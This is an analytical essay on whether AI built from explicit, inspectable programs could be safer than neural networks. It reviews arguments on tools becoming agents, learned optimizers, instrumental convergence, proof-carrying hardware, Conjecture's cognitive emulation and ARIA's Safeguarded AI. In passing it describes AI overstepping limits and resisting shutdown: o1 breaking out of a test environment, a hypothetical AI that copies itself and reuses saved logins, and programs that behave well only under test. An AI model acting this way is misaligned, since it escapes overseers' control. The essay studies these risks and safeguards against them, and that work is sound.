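The new code only chooses tasks and runs the results. This is good evidence for Chollet's view that the ability to solve problems can be separate from the goal, but it also means that anyone with a copy can end that separation.

Gwern argues that they won't. For example, people would rather be driven to their destination than be given directions. Keeping a person involved also limits speed. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a decision takes, speeding up everything else can make decisions at most 1/*h* times as fast. In a financial trading system where human approval takes half the time, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. And as machines improve, people become less able to check them. In a form of chess that paired people with computers,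 the human players at first helped a lot. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong move.

Drexler replies that speed matters mainly for tactical decisions, such as launching a defensive missile. People have more time for strategic decisions, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. This is a good reason for senior decision-makers to keep their authority, but only if they can tell which options are excellent. Drexler himself considers people who build AIs to maximise money a particularly difficult problem.

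So far, events have supported Gwern's economic argument. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, in an interview covered by TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, says companies are working to combine intelligence, generality and autonomy. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains that they do this because users want agents. Human involvement can also become a formality. For example, many of Ebner's prompts to the agents that built SafeJIT just told them to continue.

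Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a system that studies only recordings of random movements has almost no successes to learn from. An agent can try its most promising movement, improve it and try again. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it needed to play against itself to rise from professional to superhuman level.

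This argument is weaker against the synthesizer than it seems. Many of Gwern's examples of useful "actions" take place inside the computer, such as choosing which data to study or how long to work on a problem, and so did AlphaGo's practice games. A synthesizer makes similar choices whenever it decides which program to test next, and it doesn't need goals in the outside world to make them. It would be at a disadvantage mainly where it could learn only from real experiments, as in much of biology and robotics. Even there, it could propose experiments for people to run, but this would be slower.

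### When the search returns a program with a goal

A synthesizer without goals could still return a program that has them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) analyses this possibility. A search that selects programs for performing well on varied tasks may select one that itself searches for good actions. That second search needs an objective, which may differ from the one used to select the program. Evolution, for example, selected people for leaving descendants, but people often pursue other things and use contraception.

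Suppose a synthesizer has to solve 1,000 example mazes, each with a shortest route of 20 moves. A program that stored every route would contain 20,000 moves. This one is much shorter:

```
solve(maze):
    for each route, from shortest to longest:
        if the route ends on a green tile: return the route
```

If every exit in the example mazes happens to be green, a program that looks for green things will pass all the examples. In a new maze with a green plant near the entrance, it will return a route to the plant. The search has found a planner with an objective that nobody chose. This planner is harmless because it only returns a route, but the same thing could happen with a program that controls something important.

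Paul Christiano described a much stranger case in a 2016 essay on the universal prior. The universal prior is a theoretical method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far. A program *ℓ* bits long gets a weight of 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>, so each extra bit halves its weight. Christiano's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some short programs simulate a whole universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings evolve in a few of these universes.
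2. The beings work out that someone may be using the universal prior to make decisions, and that they can affect its predictions by controlling whatever part of their universe the program outputs.
3. They output correct predictions for a long time, so their program keeps its weight. At an important moment, they output a false prediction that benefits them.

An honest program has to specify both the laws of our universe and where in it the data come from. If this takes 1,000 bits and the beings' program takes 990, the beings' program has about 1,000 (2<sup>10</sup>) times the weight. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows which program would be shorter.

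Developers can make such results less likely in several ways, such as limiting how long each candidate program may run. A one-minute limit would rule out Christiano's case, because simulating the history of a universe would take longer than that. But the maze planner could run in a fraction of a second, and a limit strict enough to exclude every planner would also exclude many useful programs.

Limiting a program's length restricts how complicated its goals and plans can be. But preferring short programs doesn't discourage planning, and in the maze it favours the planner over the table of routes. A length limit also becomes weaker once the library contains a general planning routine that programs can call.

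Developers can also keep tasks myopic, giving a program credit only for its immediate answer. Skalse's hope that writing code needs no lasting goals relies on something similar. Myopic tasks remove any reward for long-term scheming, but they don't guarantee that the program lacks long-term aims, because a program that gives good answers now to gain influence later gets the same score as one that simply gives good answers.

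The last safeguard is to inspect the returned program, which is easier when it is explicit code. Anyone who reads the maze program can see the word `green` and ask whether exits are always green, whereas finding the same mistake in a neural network would take experiments. A program that behaved well only during testing would also need some way of recognising a test, such as checking the date, and a reader might notice it. Inspection works best for short programs. If the objective is in one library routine, the planner in another and the date check in a third, a reader could approve all three without realising what they do together.

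### Planning and the use of resources

Hard problems often require plans, and a good plan uses whatever resources are available. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI itself is one of those resources. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best way to run a business, the best plan may be to give the tool control of the business. The tool would then be recommending that it be made into an agent, even if it had no goals of its own.

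A plan may also require more resources than anyone expected. Drexler credits the AI researcher Marvin Minsky with the example of an AI whose only goal is to play the best possible chess, so it turns everything it can reach into chess-playing machinery. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different aims may all pursue self-preservation, more computing power and better technology, because these are useful for so many goals.

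Drexler answers that these aims are useful mainly to systems whose goals concern the distant future. Suppose an AI with one machine has to calculate as many digits of π as possible. It could stop for 50 minutes to obtain a second machine, which would double its speed.

| Time allowed | Machine time without the second machine | Machine time with it |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
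| One week | 10,080 minutes | 20,060 minutes |

Obtaining a second machine is worthwhile if the AI has more than 100 minutes to work, which is twice the time it takes to obtain one. It would be a waste of time if the AI had only an hour, but would nearly double the result if it had a week.

Time limits discourage even an intelligent AI from acquiring resources. But a more capable AI might obtain a second machine in one minute, and then any task longer than two minutes would give it a reason to do so. The limits would have to tighten as the AI improved, while people would presumably want to give it longer tasks. Developers can instead restrict the AI to the machine it has. This kind of restriction is easy to specify for computers but harder for resources such as money or people's trust.

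Planning doesn't have to lead to action, either. If a synthesizer produced a plan that included obtaining more machines, a person could reject it. But the person would have to notice that part of the plan, and Gwern mentions the worry that a summary might omit the important downside or make the plan look as attractive as possible. Gwern also warns that an intelligent tool contains planners, which may discover dangerous strategies while deciding how to plan and then carry them out. If the tool is an explicit program, developers could prevent this second problem by giving the planning code no access to files, networks or other machines, and proving that it has none.

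### Looking for goals in the code

An assessor could start with four signs of agency.

| Sign | What to look for | Harmless program with this sign |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit objective | Code that scores outcomes and chooses the best | A program that packs boxes into a van |
| Planning loop | Code that predicts the results of several actions before choosing one | A chess program |
| Persistent state | Anything that one run saves and a later run reads | A spelling checker that remembers new words |
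| External action | Messages, payments, changes to files or control of equipment | A thermostat |

None of these is worrying alone, and many useful programs have two or three. A route finder has an objective and a planning loop, but it doesn't store past journeys and can't move the car. A program with all four can pursue the same goal from day to day, so it deserves much closer attention.

Persistent state and external actions are the easiest to find. Software can list every file a program reads or writes and every outside service it contacts, including through library routines. Objectives are harder to find because they needn't look like scores. The maze program never calculates a number for how good a route is, but the condition `if the route ends on a green tile` still serves as an objective. Planning loops can also span several programs, for example if one proposes actions, another predicts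 their results and a third selects an action.

The assessor should therefore test behaviour as well. One test is to put an obstacle in the program's way, such as by blocking its usual route through a maze. A program that follows stored moves will walk into the wall, while a planner will find another way to the green tile. Moving the green tile then shows what the planner is aiming for. The assessor could also offer the program something it doesn't need for its task but that would be useful for many goals, such as a way to extend its own time limit.

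### Programs that learn after the inspection

These checks are much weaker when a program learns, because its goals may be in what it learned. The source code that runs a language model mostly multiplies numbers, and the model's training objective may be only to predict the next word. An assessor would find no goals in that code. Yet Gwern took the danger of planners inside tools more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent, which it had learned purely by predicting text. *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes OpenAI's o1 breaking out of its test environment to fix broken tests, a plan nobody would have found by reading the code that ran the model.

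The same thing could happen without a neural network. Imagine an AI that runs computing jobs for a company, with this as its main code:

```
for each situation:
    rule = the stored rule that has worked best in similar situations
    carry out rule
```

The AI has no planning loop, and its only objective is to repeat what worked. Over several months, it stores 50,000 rules. One rule copies a job to a second machine before maintenance, because copied jobs were more likely to finish. Another reuses a saved login when asking for permission would take too long. With these two rules, the AI tends to keep itself running and widen its own access, although neither aim appears in its source code. Drexler calls such tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and distinguishes them from the will of an agent. The distinction is reasonable, but tropisms could still make the AI hard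 to shut down.

Stored rules are explicit, so an assessor could search them for any mention of logins, copies or shutdowns. The search would have to continue for as long as the AI kept learning, and it would miss rules that are dangerous only in combination. If the AI could also rewrite its own code, the assessor would have to recheck the source too. The assessor could also run two copies of the AI in a sandbox, one with its stored rules and one with none, and leave a login where both could find it. If only the copy with the rules used the login, the assessor would know that the behaviour came from something the AI had learned, and could remove rules in batches until the behaviour stopped.

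## Deciding whether to steer AI development toward programs

Inspections like these help only if somebody builds an AI that allows them. The leading companies build neural networks instead. Four proposals would steer those companies, or the rest of the world, toward systems that people can read or prove things about.

### Hardware that runs only proven code

In 1998, George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would build chips that run a program only if its proof is valid, and put similar controls on DNA synthesizers, drones and chip factories. If a terrorist group wanted to release an engineered virus, the design software wouldn't produce the virus, the synthesizer wouldn't make its DNA and the drones wouldn't take off. Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and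 biohazard laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories that make them.

The plan's effect depends on which specification the chips enforce. If it requires only that a program stops and never opens a network connection, a language model with a limit on answer length could pass. If it requires that a program never helps anyone build a weapon, hardly any general-purpose AI could pass, because nobody can state that requirement formally. The plan would reduce the risk from general AI only if people could write a specification between these extremes.

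Nearly everyone would also have to adopt the approach. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global industry standard that is legally binding on every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware. They compare this to drug approval, except that the chips would enforce the rules automatically. Existing chips would still run anything, however. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year and all new ones complied, the old ones would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. But there could still be as many old chips as before, and better software would make them more dangerous.

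Tegmark and Omohundro expect little or no loss of performance but accept that the infrastructure could be very expensive. They ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. For comparison, the world economy produced about $105 trillion in 2023. The hardware would also need protection against physical attacks. In one known attack, a hidden capacitor on a chip charges a little each time a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a back door. A device could erase its cryptographic keys when it detected tampering, but an attacker could then trigger the erasure to disable the device.

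They justify the expense with Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that any statement true in every model of the axioms has a proof. They argue that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property with no proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find out how. This is reasonable in principle, but a proof can exist and be too long to find. A program with only 300 bits of memory has about 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, so nobody could prove it safe by checking them one at a time. Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence of a flaw. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raises a different doubt, that a proof about an AI in the real world would assume current physics and might become irrelevant when physicists revised it.

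### Cognitive emulation

The London company Conjecture wants AI to solve problems the way people do. According to its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a chess system should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture calls computation "Magic" when nobody understands why it works. Developers would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it was. The system's parts could be neural networks or ordinary code, as long as nothing unexpected happened inside them.

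Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes keeping a person involved and using a library of routines with human-level abilities, each built for a specific job. Conjecture (2024) described hybrids of language models and ordinary software that would perform small steps of reasoning with perfect accuracy, then combine them. That accuracy would be very important because even rare errors add up over a long task.

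The proposal assumes that a system made of human-level parts will stay at a human level. Commenters on *Cognitive Emulation* doubt this, because developers could run many copies at high speed. A thousand copies working at 50 times human speed would do 50,000 years of human work every year. Developers would therefore have to limit the whole collection as well as each part.

Conjecture concedes that this route to general AI is slower and that the systems would be less powerful than a superintelligence. One commenter asks whether users would choose them anyway, or whether lawmakers would have to ban the alternatives. Another thinks the project started about seven years too late. A third replies that a second human genome project started almost seven years after the first and finished at about the same time. But the second project had a faster method, and Conjecture expects its own to be slower.

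Conjecture's *Our Story* still presents cognitive emulation as the company's roadmap, but the newest article listed there is from December 2024. According to his Wikipedia article, co-founder Connor Leahy stopped leading the company in 2026 and is now US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that tries to prevent extinction from superintelligence. The proposal may need political work more than anything else, since it probably can't succeed unless governments restrain its competitors.

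### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has put more money behind its approach. Its programme has £59m, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that verified its outputs.

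They have since given up much of that plan. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. He now advises the programme, which Nora Ammann directs. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that £18m has moved to tools for building and checking formal models, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

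ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for systems that control physical equipment. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but concluded that high-risk models were becoming openly available anyway. A safer way to deploy AI does little to protect people from someone who uses an open model without it. The programme now focuses on making society harder to attack, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists rolling funding for this work, and the programme ends in late 2027.

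In its new form, the programme can reduce risk if AI makes proofs easy to produce and people can still audit the specifications. The operator of a water system can benefit even if nobody else takes part. The programme also reduces AI performance only slightly, because neural networks still do the work and write the proofs. Ammann leaves open whether frontier models will stay steerable enough through 2030 to be useful.

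### Ruthenis's standalone world models

Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, published an agenda in 2025 for synthesizing a world model without a planner or goals. He builds on the hypothesis, associated with Wentworth, that any efficient description of the world tends to use the same high-level concepts. If this is true, a procedure that compresses observations well enough should produce separate parts for things like trees, prices and people. Researchers could learn to read the result and use it to answer scientific questions, including how to make AI safe.

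Besides natural concepts, the agenda needs a procedure that can compress observations of the whole world into a model organised well enough for people to find what they need. An advantage is that a single research group could use the model without a worldwide agreement. But the model would only describe the world, so people would have to do the planning. Anyone with a copy could save time by attaching a planner, which would bring back the danger that the design avoids.

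### Whether programs can compete

Neural agents have far outperformed Case and Danger's purely symbolic search on the ARC puzzles, which should suit program search because their creator favours it. Ndea's library is still a plan. Programs do better in narrow jobs. The drones' decision trees came close to the networks they copied, and the factory scheduling policies outperformed neural networks, but nobody has shown that this extends to general intelligence.

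Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives a reason to expect the gap to last. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argues that methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in knowledge helps at first, but then progress slows while computers keep getting cheaper.

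The lesson is most awkward for cognitive emulation, which deliberately builds in human ways of reasoning. Conjecture acknowledges that AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is much stronger than Deep Blue, which took a lot of specialised human work.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" isn't an obvious argument against program synthesis, because it names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. But search and learning don't improve equally. In a language with thirty operations, a thousand times more computation lets a blind search try programs only about two steps longer. If a neural network guides the search by narrowing the thirty choices to three at each step, the same increase adds about six steps. Developers who want to compete will therefore keep improving the network, probably by making it larger. This could make program synthesis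 more powerful while moving more of the important decisions into a network that nobody can read.

Tegmark proposes using networks for learning but deploying only code. If Yoshua Bengio discovered a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, people would ask him to write the method as code, then verify it, rather than send him up to steer the rocket. Sutton's argument wouldn't apply to skills that fit in code, although the code would always be somewhat out of date. If extracting and verifying it took six months, its users would be competing against networks with six more months of training.

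A handicap also matters less if everyone accepts it. Suppose two companies each earn 10 with a safer, slower system. If one switches to a riskier system, it earns 15 and the other earns 3. If both switch, each earns 7. Each company earns more by switching, whatever the other does, but both would prefer a rule that stopped them from switching. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that hardware-enforced contracts could solve such problems, but persuading every company to install the hardware is the same kind of problem.

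### What could go wrong if it worked

A clear explanation of how intelligence works would help safety researchers, but it would also help anyone trying to build a more powerful AI. Conjecture withheld most technical details in 2023 because other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. ARIA has chosen instead to share its tools as open source. Dalrymple says in the ARIA interview that companies could use them to train their next models, since a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. He thinks this would benefit both sides, because models that are better at proofs also make the tools more useful.

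That trade-off seems acceptable for verification tools, since companies already train models on mathematics. It would be much worse if Ndea or Ruthenis found a new route to general AI, because publishing it would give everyone the powerful system as well as the means to inspect it.

Some advocates instead expect code to slow progress. Conjecture's *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance* contrasts neural networks, which developers can improve by adding data, with ordinary software, which becomes impossible to extend once nobody understands it. On this view, a return to software would restore that limit. The argument is weaker now that AI agents can extend programs their human supervisors haven't read, and it is unclear when those agents would get stuck.

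Understanding a system also gives people more ways to control it, such as limiting how many steps ahead it can plan. But they may not know which limit is safe. If the plan they want takes twelve steps and a harmful shortcut takes four, a limit of ten blocks only the plan they want.

Readable systems may also be easier to misuse. If a safety check is one clearly labelled line, someone who steals the program can delete it. Chollet's hypothetical 10,000 lines would take up about 400 kilobytes, small enough to email, although the knowledge base would be much larger. People can also retrain a stolen neural network to remove its safeguards, so the difference is one of degree. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the altered program would no longer have a valid proof, so a compliant chip would not run it, but the proof offers no protection on other hardware. Conjecture accepts that its approach would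 replace the risk of misaligned AI with the risk of misuse. That would be an improvement if careful people controlled the system.

Visible code can also make people too confident. Conjecture imagines a social network whose code contains a line that makes posts by an ethnic minority 10% less popular. A court could find the line, the person who wrote it and the managers who approved it, whereas a company with a learned recommender can blame "the algorithm". This is a good argument for code that people write, but in a synthesized program the same bias might come from a dozen constants that each look harmless and that nobody chose.

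The same essay retells a former employee's account of the Oracle database, which has millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands. After each change, engineers run millions of tests, which takes days. Conjecture argues that neural networks are even worse, because Oracle can at least test parts of its code separately. That is a fair point, but the story also shows that an AI built from programs could become too complex for anyone to fully understand. Regulators could reduce false confidence by requiring audits of how well people understand the code, instead of settling for access to it.

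### Using programs for part of the work

Programs can make neural networks safer without replacing them. One option is to verify the infrastructure that an AI might attack. Ammann points to HACMS, a US military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of which was a helicopter that could carry people. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to communicate over dedicated wires and now often use the internet. Tegmark is working with others to verify the messaging app Signal. These defences work against any attacker, whether a person, a neural network or a program-built AI. They don't help if an AI persuades an authorised person to let it in.

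Another option is to have networks write tools that are proven correct. Tegmark reports that AI's success rate at proving existing programs correct rose from 68% to 96% in a year. A London start-up has raised $2.2 million for Alan, an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). A network can still use proven tools for the wrong purpose, but it can't make them break the rules that the proofs cover.

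People could also use explicit programs only for high-stakes decisions. A hospital might let a neural network write letters and summarise records, while a verified program limits drug doses. The system then needs a way to identify high-stakes decisions. If it uses a neural classifier that misses 1% of 10,000 such decisions, 100 will bypass the program. The hospital can avoid this by sending every drug pump command through the program. This works well when the danger comes from a few physical actions, but less well when it comes from what an AI tells people.

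Full replacement would do more than partial use, because it could remove the unreadable AI itself. But it needs a competitive program-built AI and cooperation from nearly everyone. Partial use needs neither, and people can begin with the systems where failure would do the most harm. ARIA's change of plan is good evidence for starting there.

### Whether new rules favour an architecture

Recent proposals for regulation focus on evidence and control. On 18 November 2026, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, a report on AI safety and security. It identifies ten gaps in the country's rules, including access to models, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release and the power to stop a system. None of the ten headings mentions an architecture, so a developer could in principle meet such requirements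 with either a neural network or synthesized programs.

Rules like these could still favour programs indirectly. The committee also wants enforceable containment, and a verified sandbox would be better evidence of containment than a list of failed escape attempts. If regulators accepted proofs of easily specified properties, companies would have a reason to produce them. But a rule requiring proof that a whole general AI is safe would currently exclude program-built AI as well as neural networks, since nobody knows how to write the specification.

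### When to fund, require or ignore the approach

A funder can accept a lower chance of success than a regulator can. As an illustration, if a general AI built from programs has a 12% chance of working, and a one in four chance of being both legible and widely adopted if it does, the overall chance is 3%. That could justify a research grant, but not a rule that makes every developer depend on the result.

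| Decision | When it makes sense | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund proofs for critical infrastructure | People can specify the important properties, and AI makes attacks easier | Worth funding now |
| Fund research on program-built general AI | The work tests early whether large libraries stay legible, and the researchers agree in advance what to publish | Worth some small bets |
| Require proofs for particular components | The property is easy to specify, and several suppliers can prove it at a reasonable cost | Reasonable for some sandboxes and access controls |
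| Require explicit programs for certain decisions | A program performs about as well as a network, and every such decision passes through it | Depends on the task |
| Require all general AI to be program-built | A competitive system exists, people can inspect it at full size, and nearly all governments and chipmakers will enforce the rule | Too early, since no such system exists |
| Ignore the approach for a task | Nobody can define a correct answer, and mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse | Sensible for sorting holiday photographs |
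| Stop funding the general version | Its libraries become unreadable as they grow, or its neural guide ends up doing most of the work | Nobody has built a large enough system to tell |
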